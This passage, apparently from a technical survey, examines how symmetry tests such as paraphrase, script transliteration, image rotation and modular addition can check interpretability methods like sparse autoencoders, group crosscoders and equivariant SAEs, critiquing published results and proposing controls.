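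A paraphrase test needs its own baseline, because rewriting can add clues. In the medical study, the rewriting model tended to make correct answers longer than wrong ones. A classifier that used only word counts reached an AUC of 0.60 to 0.77 on the rewritten questions, a range that includes the probes' average of about 0.68 outside the textbook style. Mishra and colleagues point out that their probes still averaged 0.653 on the exam's original answers, where word counts gave only 0.52, so the probes can't depend on length alone. They also argue that the clue doesn't affect their comparisons, since they built every version in the same way. But a clue present in every style could make a probe look more stable than it is. Rewriting the answers with matched lengths would show how much of the apparent robustness to style remains.

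## Testing sparse autoencoder features with rewritten text

If the texts that activate a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature all describe football injuries, researchers will probably label it "football injuries". But these texts can't show which football injuries the feature misses, because they all activate it. Researchers can find such misses by rewriting the texts. For example, if "The striker tore a ligament" activates the feature, "The forward ruptured a ligament" should activate it too.

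### Sensitivity to similar text

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it activates on texts similar to those that already activate it. They estimate it in four steps:

1. Search 2 million tokens of ordinary text for passages that activate the feature, and keep 15 of them, including the ten strongest.
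2. Show these to a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, with the activating words marked, and ask it for new passages of the same kind.
3. Run ten new passages through the original model and the SAE.
4. Report the fraction that activate the feature.

GPT-4.1-mini receives no description of the feature. Automatic descriptions are sometimes too general, and in a test based on them, a bad description could make a feature look unreliable.

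The main experiment used an SAE with about a million features, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features and kept 2,061. They dropped features with fewer than 15 activating passages. They also cut each passage to about 20 tokens and dropped any feature that stayed active on fewer than 90% of its shortened passages, since it would probably not activate reliably on short generated text either. In a wider comparison of SAEs, the second rule alone excluded 51% of features at a width of 65,000 and 79% at a width of one million. The results therefore describe fairly common features that depend on nearby words.

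Of the remaining features, 1,347 scored at least 0.9 for interpretability. Most of these passed, but 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they missed at least half of the new passages despite their high interpretability scores. Sensitivity was 0.2 or less for 23 of them.

A low sensitivity could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini wrote poor imitations. To check this, annotators compared individual passages with a feature's real examples, without knowing where each passage came from. Of 62 generated passages that had failed to activate the feature, they judged 79% "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of 24 passages that did activate it. They rated all 16 passages written for a different feature as unrelated or only weakly related, so they weren't approving everything.

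The generated passages therefore seem to be fair tests, although with only 24 real passages, the results don't rule out a true gap of 20 percentage points. Annotators also judge content, and might not notice when a word comes too early in a passage for the model to have any context. About 30% of the generated passages had five or fewer tokens before the target word, and these failed more often. Eight highly interpretable features had a sensitivity of zero, and Tian and colleagues think early target words may explain three of them.

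### Similar text is not paraphrase

Tian and colleagues illustrate their method with a watermelon feature. Every passage they show, real or generated, contains the word "watermelon", but the rest of the text varies, from a sorbet recipe to an eating contest. A paraphrase instead keeps the meaning of a passage and changes the words, perhaps including the one that activates the feature.

A feature that detects only the word "watermelon" could therefore get a perfect sensitivity score. So could the "Stark" feature described earlier, which came from a network with random weights. The test usefully measures whether a feature responds consistently to the pattern in its own examples, but it is not a symmetry test. The new passages differ in meaning from the old ones, so their meaning doesn't determine how the feature should respond.

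### Rare features under paraphrase

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, apply the same idea to paraphrases. For feature i, they define

sensitivity = average over texts x that activate i of P(i is active on a paraphrase of x).

The researchers trained TopK sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model from 2019. A TopK SAE computes a score for every feature, keeps the k highest and sets any negative scores among them to zero. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers reviewed them by hand.

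Developers usually increase an SAE's width and k together. When Huang and colleagues went from 3,072 features with k = 32 to 12,288 features with k = 128, the sensitivity of rare features (those active on 0.5 to 5% of activations) fell from 0.650 to 0.585. The sensitivity of common features fell less, from 0.998 to 0.956. These averages exclude about three-quarters of the larger SAE's working features, which were active on less than 0.5% of activations.

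To find out whether width or k was responsible, the researchers trained SAEs with every combination of three widths and three values of k. The table gives the average rare-feature sensitivity at each level.

| | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 32, 64, 128 | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Width = 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Raising k from 32 to 128 lowered sensitivity by 14.8 percentage points, while the averages for the three widths differed by only 1.9 points. Raising k also reduced the SAEs' reconstruction error, so a developer who chose an SAE by that measure would tend to pick one with less stable rare features.

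### How a tiny change removes a feature

Suppose an SAE with k = 3 gives these invented scores to a sentence about an injured footballer and to its paraphrase.

| Feature | Score, original | Score, paraphrase | Active, original | Active, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 5.00 | 4.90 | yes | yes |
| Injury | 3.00 | 3.05 | yes | yes |
| Hospital | 1.52 | 1.50 | yes | no |
| Pain | 1.50 | 1.51 | no | yes |

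The "hospital" score falls by 0.02, but "pain" overtakes it, so the SAE's output for "hospital" goes from 1.52 to 0. The two sets of active features share only two of four members, even though the two columns of scores have a cosine similarity of 0.9999.

Huang and colleagues call the distance between an active feature's score and the cutoff its margin. In the example, the margin of "hospital" is 1.52 − 1.50 = 0.02. A feature drops out when the paraphrase lowers its margin below zero, so features with small margins should drop out most often. In the experiments, 94.1% of the features closest to the cutoff dropped out, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. Ranking features by margin predicted which ones would drop out, with an AUC of 0.728 at one layer and 0.747 to 0.850 at six others.

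The 94.1% may be too high. The analysis covers 37,756 cases, almost exactly 128 for each of the 295 paraphrase pairs, so it seems to include every feature that made the top 128. Some of those features have negative scores, which the SAE sets to zero, so they were never active. The same doubt applies to the paper's individual examples, because Huang and colleagues warn that the features in them often scored zero or below on the original text. In one example, a feature with a margin of 0.022 fell from 128th place to 155th when "BIGBANG is one of those musical entities that transcends language" was rewritten as "BIGBANG is a musical group that surpasses language barriers".

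The pattern also appears in a JumpReLU SAE, where each feature has its own learned threshold instead of having to rank among the k most active, as in TopK. Huang and colleagues tested one on Gemma-2-9B and found that 61.8% of the features nearest their thresholds dropped out, compared with 1.5% of those farthest away.

A larger k makes the selected features more sensitive to paraphrasing because scores are closer together further down the ranking. With k = 2, the example's cutoff would fall in the wide gap between 3.00 and 1.52, and the paraphrase would not change which features are selected. In the real SAEs, the gap between the last selected score and the first rejected one was below 0.01 for 10% of texts at k = 32, 27% at k = 64 and 54% at k = 128.

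But a larger k also adds many weaker features to the average. A text's hundredth-strongest feature, for example, can be active in an SAE with k = 128 but not in one with k = 32. These weak features drop out easily, so average sensitivity could fall even if every strong feature stayed as stable as before. Comparing only the 32 highest-scoring features for each text, in every SAE, would show how much of the 14.8-point drop comes from the added weak features.

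### The repair

Huang and colleagues tried to fix the problem with an extra training penalty called pairwise rank stabilization. The penalty applies to each feature active on the original text unless its score on the paraphrase is at least 0.01 higher than a smoothed average of the scores just below the cutoff. In the example, it would push the score for "hospital" back up.

The penalty raised rare-feature sensitivity from 0.467 to 0.555, a gain of 8.83 points, on 1,712 held-out paraphrase pairs. Reconstruction barely changed. The gain was 12.3 points on the smaller collection used to choose the method and its settings. The penalty had little effect on other models, with a gain of 1.7 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B and a loss of 0.8 on Gemma-2-9B. A simpler penalty that widened the gap at the cutoff for every text lowered sensitivity by 15.6 points and quadrupled the reconstruction error.

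The paper also reports how often a rare feature active on one text was active on a paraphrase of an unrelated text, and this comparison makes the gain look less impressive.

| | True paraphrase | Unrelated paraphrase | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.690 | 0.452 | 0.238 |
| Repaired SAE | 0.755 | 0.507 | 0.248 |

The repair raised activity on true paraphrases by 6.5 points and on unrelated text by 5.5, so most of the improvement seems to come from features staying active more readily on any text. The penalty also trains on paraphrase pairs, which makes it circular to use a better paraphrase score as evidence that the features describe the model.

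The score of 0.452 for unrelated text is surprisingly high for features active on at most 5% of activations. A likely cause is that Huang and colleagues trained the SAE on single-token activations but tested it on the average activation over a whole text, and averaging removes much of what distinguishes one text from another. The baseline for the sensitivity scores is therefore well above zero, so a paraphrase test should always report the score for unrelated text beside the main result.

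### Why the two studies disagree

Tian and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern. Across 29 JumpReLU SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 at a width of 65,000 to 0.85–0.87 at a width of one million. At a given width, SAEs with more active features had higher sensitivity. Both trends remained after the researchers controlled for how often features were active. The decline with width also appeared in seven SAE designs, including TopK, so design can't explain the disagreement.

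The findings on width may be compatible. The widest SAE in Huang and colleagues' grid had 12,288 features, far fewer than the narrowest of the 29 JumpReLU SAEs. Huang and colleagues also tested larger SAEs on Gemma-2-9B, keeping k at 64 and increasing the width from 16,384 to 65,536. Rare-feature sensitivity fell slightly, from 0.672 to 0.647, which is the direction Tian and colleagues would expect.

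The findings on the number of active features are harder to reconcile, but they may differ because the two studies start from different texts. Tian and colleagues imitate passages, most of which activate a feature very strongly. Good imitations should also score well, and a more lenient cutoff lets more of them pass. Huang and colleagues start from every active feature, however weak, so a more lenient cutoff adds weak features that a paraphrase can easily remove. Both results could hold for the same SAE. Running both tests on the same set of SAEs and grouping the results by how strongly the original text activated each feature would test this explanation.

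### What a dropout can mean

A feature that tracks wording may be working correctly when it is active on a text but inactive on its paraphrase. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that some of the most useful features for recognising AI-written peer reviews responded to the word "thorough" or to double colons after bold headings. A paraphrase that removes "thorough" should switch off the feature for that word, which would be a problem only if someone had labelled the feature "praise for careful work".

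Labels sometimes overstate what a feature represents. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined features that were much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary text. Inserting a few words or phrases strongly associated with a feature into ordinary text raised the activation of 45 to 90% of these features, depending on the model, layer and dataset, though for some the effect was small. For 248 features that had passed this test, the researchers then had a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, write paraphrases of reasoning passages that kept the reasoning but suppressed the feature, as well as passages without reasoning that activated it. None of the 248 met the researchers' criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.

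The word-insertion result is good evidence that many of these features respond to wording. The paraphrase result is weaker evidence, because Gemini had up to ten rounds to search for failures and needed only three successful paraphrases. Almost any feature might fail such a search. The experiment also lacked a positive control, such as a feature already known to track meaning. Paraphrases written without knowledge of the feature would give a failure rate that is easier to interpret.

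Dugan and colleagues ran a reverse test, in which they gave a language model the description of one feature and asked it to rewrite a document to remove only that feature. This is an answer-changing transformation, since the targeted feature should change and the others should not. In the best case, the targeted features shifted by 0.74 on a normalised scale and the others by 0.14. In the worst case, the shifts were 0.25 and 0.22, so the rewriting changed the targeted features only slightly more than the others.

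A dropout can also come from the language model itself, if it represents the paraphrase differently. Sin, Huseynov and Zhang (2025), in *Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders*, took English phrases that strongly activated features of Gemma-2-2B and translated them into nine languages. Features were up to 26% less active for languages with less training data, such as Hindi and Malayalam, than for languages with more. The model's own activations looked more stable, with a cosine similarity to English above 0.8 in the middle layers for most languages. The SAE might therefore be at fault, but so might the model, because a high cosine similarity can hide the differences that matter. The model also did much worse in some of these languages, scoring 54% on a set of science questions in English and 26% in Malayalam. Machine translation may also have introduced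 errors.

Finally, the SAE may lose a feature that the model still represents, as in the "hospital" example. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to a text could alter the SAE's features without notably affecting the model's activations. A more specific feature can also replace a general one, which SAE researchers call absorption. In Tian and colleagues' example, a "math" feature stays inactive because an "algebra" feature is active instead. A tester should therefore check which features became active when the expected one became inactive.

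Three measurements help to separate these explanations:

| Explanation | Feature when the paraphrase keeps the key words | Feature's score when it drops out | Probe for the concept, trained on several wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature tracks wording | Stays active | Usually far below the cutoff | Works on the paraphrase |
| The model represents the paraphrase differently | May drop out | Usually far below the cutoff | Works less well on the paraphrase |
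| The SAE lost the feature at its cutoff | May drop out | Just below the cutoff | Works on the paraphrase |

The causes can combine. A feature partly tied to wording might score slightly lower under paraphrase and then drop out only because many other features score close to the cutoff. Absorption may also leave a feature's score far below the cutoff even though the model still represents the concept.

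Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, sorted dropouts in a related way. They put adjectives in front of nouns and recorded which of the noun's features disappeared, reasoning that a yellow shovel is still a shovel. For each lost feature, they checked whether it had been active in an earlier layer and whether its score was near zero or strongly negative. They treat a score near zero as weak evidence for the feature and a strongly negative one as suppression. They found many more changes in the active features than people's sense of the change in meaning would suggest. They also note that a TopK SAE can't pass this test perfectly, because any new feature for "yellow" has to replace another active feature.

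Some researchers already rely on features staying active when a text is paraphrased. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) uses the similarity between two texts' SAE features to measure whether a paraphrase preserved meaning. If paraphrasing pushes some features below the SAE's cutoff, this score will misclassify some faithful paraphrases as changes of meaning.

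### An exact symmetry for text

Serbian allows a cleaner test than paraphrase because it is written in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a fixed rule converts one into the other without loss. Switching alphabets twice returns the original text, so these transformations form an exact group, unlike rewording. The model still receives very different input because the two versions are split into different tokens.

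Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, compared the active features for 30 sentences and their variants in five Gemma models. Karne measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of features active for both texts divided by the number active for either. The same Serbian sentence in Latin and Cyrillic scored 0.58 on average, compared with about 0.54 for paraphrases in one alphabet and 0.28 for unrelated sentences. The Latin-Cyrillic score rose from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest.

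*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) is a larger study, using 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian, with paraphrases that native speakers checked and corrected. On Gemma-3-27B, the Jaccard index between the sets of active features was 0.73 for a change of alphabet, 0.63 for an English paraphrase and 0.50 for Serbian compared with Russian. It was still 0.39 for an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase, which differ in language, alphabet and wording, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. The active features as a group therefore carry a good deal of information about meaning.

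Individual features were less reliable. Karne selected features whose labels described content, such as "political leaders", and which were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. The table shows how often these features were inactive on other versions of the same sentence.

| Version | Layer 16 | Layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 20.8% | 25.6% |
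| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 21.3% | 34.6% |

The selection favours English and Russian, so the gap between English and Serbian is probably too large. But it favours neither Serbian alphabet, and the meaning and wording are identical in both, so the 9-point gap between them at layer 53 is good evidence that these features depend partly on the form of the text. Karne suggests that the model saw less Cyrillic Serbian in training, in which case the gap would come from the model rather than a fault in the SAE.

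Karne also notes that a more general feature may activate when the expected one does not. The missing features' scores in Cyrillic would help test both possibilities. If the scores are just below the threshold, the SAE's cutoff is probably responsible. If they are far below it, and a probe for the same concept also works less well in Cyrillic, the model itself probably represents the two alphabets differently.

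## Recovering a known rotation from a vision network's activations

An interpretability method can be tested by using it to work out how a network's activations change as a picture rotates, then comparing the result with known facts about rotation. For example, four quarter-turns return any picture to its original orientation, and a straight line looks the same after only two. If the method's output matches these facts without having them built in, that is better evidence for the method than an explanation that stays the same as the picture rotates. Working out the change is harder, and an explanation may stay the same only because it doesn't depend on the picture.

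### Neurons that take turns

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network from 2014 that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) reported that many of the network's neurons are rotated, flipped or recoloured copies of one another, although nothing in its design requires this. One layer, mixed3b, has ten neurons that detect curves, and each responds most strongly to a different orientation.

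These curve detectors are equivariant in the sense defined earlier. Let f(x) be the list of their responses at one point in the image. Rotating the image about that point should move the activity from one neuron to another, so g′ reorders the list. With four detectors spaced 90 degrees apart, a curve might produce the responses (9, 2, 0, 2), which a quarter-turn would change to (2, 9, 2, 0).

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) checked this by rotating natural images that activated one of the neurons and recording how the whole family responded. Each neuron was most active near its preferred orientation, and as one neuron's activation fell, another's rose. They also drew artificial curves, which let them vary orientation, radius and colour separately. The best drawings activated a neuron up to 24 standard deviations more than the average image did, and colour made little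 difference.

The symmetry is only approximate. The ten neurons leave two large gaps and some smaller ones in the range of orientations. Barely visible changes to a drawn curve also sometimes moved a neuron's activation by several standard deviations.

The weights support the same account, which matters because they are the mechanism rather than its output. Olah and colleagues found that each curve detector is excited by detectors of the same orientation in the previous layer and inhibited by those of the opposite orientation. The spatial pattern of these weights also rotates from one detector to the next.

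As expected, different shapes also repeat after different angles. Some families of neurons, such as line detectors, repeat after 180 degrees, and detectors of hatched textures repeat after 90. Neurons that respond to one hue on the left and the opposite hue on the right have a less obvious symmetry, because swapping the two hues has the same effect as a half-turn.

### Why a sparse autoencoder splits curves by orientation

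In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the network's early layers. Some of the resulting features matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to orientations between the ones those neurons detect. The network therefore seems to represent these intermediate orientations through combinations of neurons.

The design of an SAE encourages it to use many features for one kind of curve. Suppose a layer represents a curve's orientation θ as a point on a circle, (cos θ, sin θ). An SAE feature has a fixed direction, and only its strength can vary. If only one feature can be active at a time, the SAE can exactly reproduce only the points that lie in the direction of some feature. With evenly spaced features, the average squared error is 18% of the circle's squared radius for 4 features, 5% for 8 and 1.3% for 16.

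If two features may be active at once, four features at right angles can reproduce the whole circle exactly. A curve at 45 degrees would activate two of them at a strength of 0.71 each. But many SAEs are penalised for total activation, which would be 1.41 here, compared with 1 for a single feature pointing the right way, so extra features still reduce the training loss. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) found that SAEs could slightly lower their loss on an artificial circle by covering it with more features. The paper warns that SAEs may do this instead of learning rarer features.

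The same pattern appears in a language model. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) studied concepts that form curved surfaces in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and found that SAEs cover each surface with features that respond to small regions of it.

A feature for "curve at 40 degrees" should therefore switch off when the curve turns to 130 degrees. The tester should check that another feature takes over, and that features activate in order of their preferred orientations. A range of orientations where no feature responds but a probe can still detect the curve would be a real defect.

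In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) replaced single directions with blocks of directions that switch on together. One block stayed active for curves of every orientation in InceptionV1, and the activation's position within the block showed which way the curve faced. They conclude that splitting by orientation is an artefact of the SAE and not a property of the network. This seems a little too strong, because the network's own neurons also respond to different orientations, although the exact number of pieces does depend on the SAE.

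Fel and colleagues then rotated artificial curves through a full circle and split the block's response into waves that repeat once, twice, three times and so on per turn. The first three waves accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. Enough waves can describe any closed loop, so they also report a random baseline and describe the block's pattern as far from random. Repeating the analysis on a convolutional network with random weights would be a useful further control, because such a network would probably also respond smoothly as a curve turns, which favours slow waves.

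Their method also works for transformations other than rotation. They rendered twelve 3D models while moving the sun across the sky and ran the images through DINOv3, a recent vision transformer. The strength of one block closely followed the known brightness of the scene at every height of the sun.

### Group crosscoders

Finding the curve neurons took a lot of manual work. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) automated the search with a variant of the SAE. An ordinary SAE reconstructs the activations it receives, whereas a group crosscoder takes the activations for an upright picture and predicts those for every rotated and flipped version of it.

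Gorton used 16 rotations in steps of 22.5 degrees, each with and without a flip, which makes a group of 32 transformations. Let a(I) be the n activations at one point of the picture I. The encoder computes the features from the upright picture alone:

f = ReLU(W a(I) + b),

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. The decoder turns f into 32 blocks of n numbers, one block for each transformation. The loss is

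Σ ‖a(gI) − â(gI)‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖,

where the first sum runs over the 32 transformations, â(gI) is the predicted block, dᵢ is the decoder vector of feature i, and λ sets how strongly the training favours few active features. For each transformed picture, Gorton read the activations at the point corresponding to the original one, and used only points inside a circle to avoid the edges.

Each feature's decoder vector then describes what the feature contributes at every angle. To find a feature's symmetry, Gorton computed the cosine similarity between the blocks of its decoder vector. The blocks matched again only after a full 360 degrees for curve features, but also after 180 degrees for a line feature.

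The loss does not require the block for 180 degrees to resemble the block for 0 degrees, so a crosscoder with muddled features would not have shown this repetition. The resemblance between the two blocks is good evidence that the "line" feature follows lines.

This result is much weaker evidence about what the network learned. A perfect line looks the same after a half-turn, so any network, even an untrained one, gives identical activations for both pictures. In photographs, the two sides of a line usually differ in brightness or colour, and a trained network may have learned to ignore this difference. Training a crosscoder on an InceptionV1 with random weights would show how much of the repetition comes from the pictures. Gorton also shows the block comparison for only three features, so the success rate is unknown.

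The blocks can also show which features belong to the same family. If feature j detects the same shape as feature i at another angle, then cyclically shifting j's blocks by the right number of steps should reproduce i. Gorton scored each pair of features by the highest cosine across all 32 rearrangements, and the features formed clearer groups than those of an ordinary SAE. But Gorton compared the ordinary SAE's features by plain cosine, which does not allow for rotation, so some of the improvement may come from the different similarity measure.

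### A matrix for the rotation

In *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Erdogan and Lucic separate what is in a picture from its orientation. Their SAE is meant to produce the same features for every orientation, and a matrix M describes how a quarter-turn of the picture changes the activations.

They tried three ways of making the features invariant. In the simplest, the SAE receives the activations for a rotated picture and has to reconstruct those for the upright one:

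‖ψ(x) − SAE(ψ(gx))‖²,

where ψ(x) is the network's activations for x. The SAE can do this only by discarding the orientation. They fit M independently by minimising

‖ψ(gᵖx) − Mᵖψ(x)‖²,

where p is the number of quarter-turns. The same matrix, applied once, twice or three times, has to account for all the rotations. For groups that include flips, they fit a second matrix.

The SAE's features are trained to be invariant, so their invariance is not evidence of anything. M's fit of more than 97%, mentioned earlier, is more interesting, but it has to be compared with the fit of the identity matrix, which assumes that rotation changes nothing. The 2025 version of the paper reported an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.987 for small networks trained on pictures of simple shapes, against 0.05 and 0.49 for the identity. M therefore explained at least 97% of the variance that the identity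 left unexplained. For a vision transformer trained on photographs, M scored 0.981, but the identity already scored 0.950. M explained only 62% of the remaining variance in this case, a much less impressive result than the raw scores suggest.

To test whether the SAEs' features were useful, Erdogan and Lucic also trained probes to answer 180 yes-or-no questions about the pictures, such as whether a picture contains a particular shape and whether that shape is in a given position or orientation. Each picture had four of eight possible shapes, one in each quarter. The table gives F1 scores for quarter-turns, with eight active features per picture and probes limited to reconstructions from eight features. An F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms, and equals 1 for a perfect probe.

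| Question | Ordinary SAE | Ordinary SAE, four times as wide | Equivariant SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the shape present? | 0.779 | 0.773 | 0.835 |
| Is it present in this orientation? | 0.747 | 0.728 | 0.863 |
| Is it present in this position? | 0.539 | 0.494 | 0.609 |
| Is it present in this position and orientation? | 0.602 | 0.563 | 0.696 |

The wider SAE had enough room for a separate copy of each feature in each of the four orientations, but it did slightly worse than the narrow one. So although splitting features by orientation is understandable, it does not guarantee that the resulting features are useful.

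The equivariant SAE has an advantage in this comparison because its formula is given the number of quarter-turns applied, which it uses to turn the upright reconstruction back to the picture's actual orientation. An ordinary SAE has to encode this information in its features. This difference may account for some of the gain on questions about orientation, which is the largest in the table. The gain of 0.056 on the first question is smaller but easier to attribute to better features.

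The equivariant SAEs were better at these questions even though they reconstructed the activations less accurately. The same thing happened on artificial data with known features, where they recovered the true features better than ordinary SAEs once there were many. Korznikov and colleagues similarly found that an SAE can reconstruct its data well and still miss most of the true features.

### Checks on the fitted matrix

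A good fit would be stronger evidence of what the network learned if an untrained network fitted worse. Erdogan and Lucic do not report this control, and their pictures make a good fit unusually easy. The eight shapes give 28 distinct combinations of shape and orientation, and each can appear in four positions, so every picture is a sum of pieces from a set of 112. A quarter-turn just exchanges pieces within this set.

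If the network were a single random linear layer with 256 outputs, the size of the layer in the small networks, the 112 pieces would almost certainly produce 112 linearly independent activation vectors. Some matrix would then map each piece's vector exactly to that of its rotated copy, and R² would be 1 although the layer had learned nothing. Real networks are not linear, so an untrained one would fit less well, but how much less has to be tested. Photographs are a harder test because they are not made from a short list of pieces. The paper also covers networks for images of galaxies and blood cells, and an untrained version of either would make a good control.

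M should also behave like a quarter-turn when applied repeatedly, so M⁴ should leave the activations unchanged. A high R² for one turn does not guarantee this. Suppose the activations lie on a circle and M turns them by 85 degrees instead of 90. The R² for one turn would be 0.992, but after four turns the activations would be off by 20 degrees and the R² would be 0.88.

For the artificial data, Erdogan and Lucic built the rotation matrix to satisfy this rule. They don't report how closely the matrices they fitted to real networks follow it. Calculating M⁴ would not be a fair test of those matrices, because the training loss includes four quarter-turns and so pushes M⁴ towards the identity. M also starts as the identity, and the loss doesn't change it in directions that the activations never use. A stricter test would fit M to single quarter-turns only, then apply it two, three and four times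 to the activations of new pictures.

Finally, the tester needs to know whether the network uses the structure that M describes. The tester can replace the activations for an upright picture with Mψ(x) and run the remaining layers. If M captures what the network uses, the output should match the output for the rotated picture. Lenc and Vedaldi similarly inserted their fitted maps into AlexNet. This test would be especially easy with the small networks in Erdogan and Lucic's study, which are autoencoders trained to redraw their input. Given Mψ(x), the second half of the network should draw the picture turned by 90 degrees.

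This check can give a different result from a probe. In an exploratory 2026 experiment on a classifier of gravitational lenses (galaxies whose gravity bends the light of objects behind them), probes identified rotations and flips about equally well in two versions of the network. But replacing activations at the same layer affected the output 3.6 times as much in one version as in the other. The versions also differed in how accurately they reconstructed the lens, which could explain the whole gap.

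### Molecules, before and after training

We know from physics that rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged and rotates the forces on its atoms. But according to *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, researchers who have trained SAEs on models of proteins and molecules have overlooked symmetries. The most thorough measurements in this field come from studies of the models' activations as a whole rather than SAE features.

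Many of these models have no built-in rotation symmetry but learn it quickly from rotated examples. *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* (Shen, Nowara and Maser, 2025) found that within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps, imperfect symmetry accounted for 2% or less of the loss on new data.

In *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026) examined the layers of PET, an unconstrained transformer. They split a layer's activations into parts according to how they change as the input rotates. As a simplified example, suppose the input is rotated in quarter-turns and a unit's activations in the four orientations are 5, 3, 5 and 3. The constant part is the average, 4, and the rest alternates between +1 and −1, repeating after each half-turn. Since 4² = 16 and 1² = 1, the constant part accounts for 16/17, or 94%, of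 the unit's average squared activation. Domina and colleagues do the same for all rotations and reflections in three dimensions.

The split doesn't assume that a matrix like M exists, but it also can't fail, because any four numbers can be divided this way. The results are informative because Domina and colleagues also measured the network before training. Its outputs were already almost constant under rotation, whatever they were supposed to predict. Early in training, the output for forces suddenly changed from mostly constant to mostly rotating with the molecule, as forces should. A tester who looked only at the trained network's energy output could have credited training with an invariance that was largely present before training.

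They also linked the internal structure to the output by training PET to predict a quantity that changes sign when a molecule is replaced by its mirror image. The network's last step is a weighted sum of features, so it can't produce such a quantity unless some features have a part that changes sign in the same way. For about 120 passes through the data, this part was nearly absent and the model learned almost nothing. The part then appeared in several layers at once, and the error fell steeply.

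The reverse doesn't hold, because a layer can contain structure that doesn't affect the output. In the model trained to predict energies and forces, sizeable parts of the last set of features had the wrong symmetry for the output, but the final weighted sum removed most of them.

How well PET respects rotation depends on the measure. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) reports equivariance scores above 0.98 for models with built-in symmetry and a score near zero for PET. Domina and colleagues found that PET's symmetry error was typically only 10% of its total error for energy and 31% for forces. These results are compatible because an error can be far above rounding level and still be too small to matter in practice.

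The remaining symmetry errors may help flag predictions that should not be trusted. *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (2026) found that larger symmetry errors tend to accompany larger prediction errors. A small symmetry error is less informative. When Domina and colleagues gave PET a target with very fine angular detail, the model failed to learn it and predicted values close to zero everywhere, which lowered its symmetry error because zero is the same from every angle.

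## Networks trained on group operations

Most of the symmetries in earlier sections hold only approximately or need checking case by case. Some small networks learn a task that is itself a group operation, so its symmetries are exact and known in advance. The best-studied task is modular addition, where a + b modulo p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1. Adding k to a and subtracting k from b never changes the answer, and researchers can run the network on every possible input. These are the conditions under which a symmetry should be most likely to single out the correct explanation of a network.

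### The Fourier account of modular addition

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised these pairs, and only after about 10,000 passes through the data could it add pairs it hadn't seen. From its weights and activations, they worked out this procedure:

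1. Place each number on a circle. For a frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p, and the network stores cos(wa) and sin(wa).
2. Add the two angles, using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. Give each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
4. Do this at several frequencies and add up the scores.

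The circle gives the remainder because a sum past 113 wraps around to the start. The last step is needed because a single frequency barely separates the correct answer from some wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. At frequency 35, the same answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out.

The network used the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of five cosines, one for each frequency, accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Replacing the scores with this sum lowered the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing any one of the five frequencies greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%.

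Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks, changing only the random seed. All four used the same procedure but with different frequencies. One used 40, 44 and 53, none of which the first network had used.

### Two frequencies that pass the same test

A smaller modulus shows why the symmetry can't identify the frequency. Let p = 5 and let the correct answer be 3. There are only two distinct frequencies, since frequencies 3 and 4 give the same cosines as 2 and 1.

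| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at frequency 1 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Score at frequency 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 |

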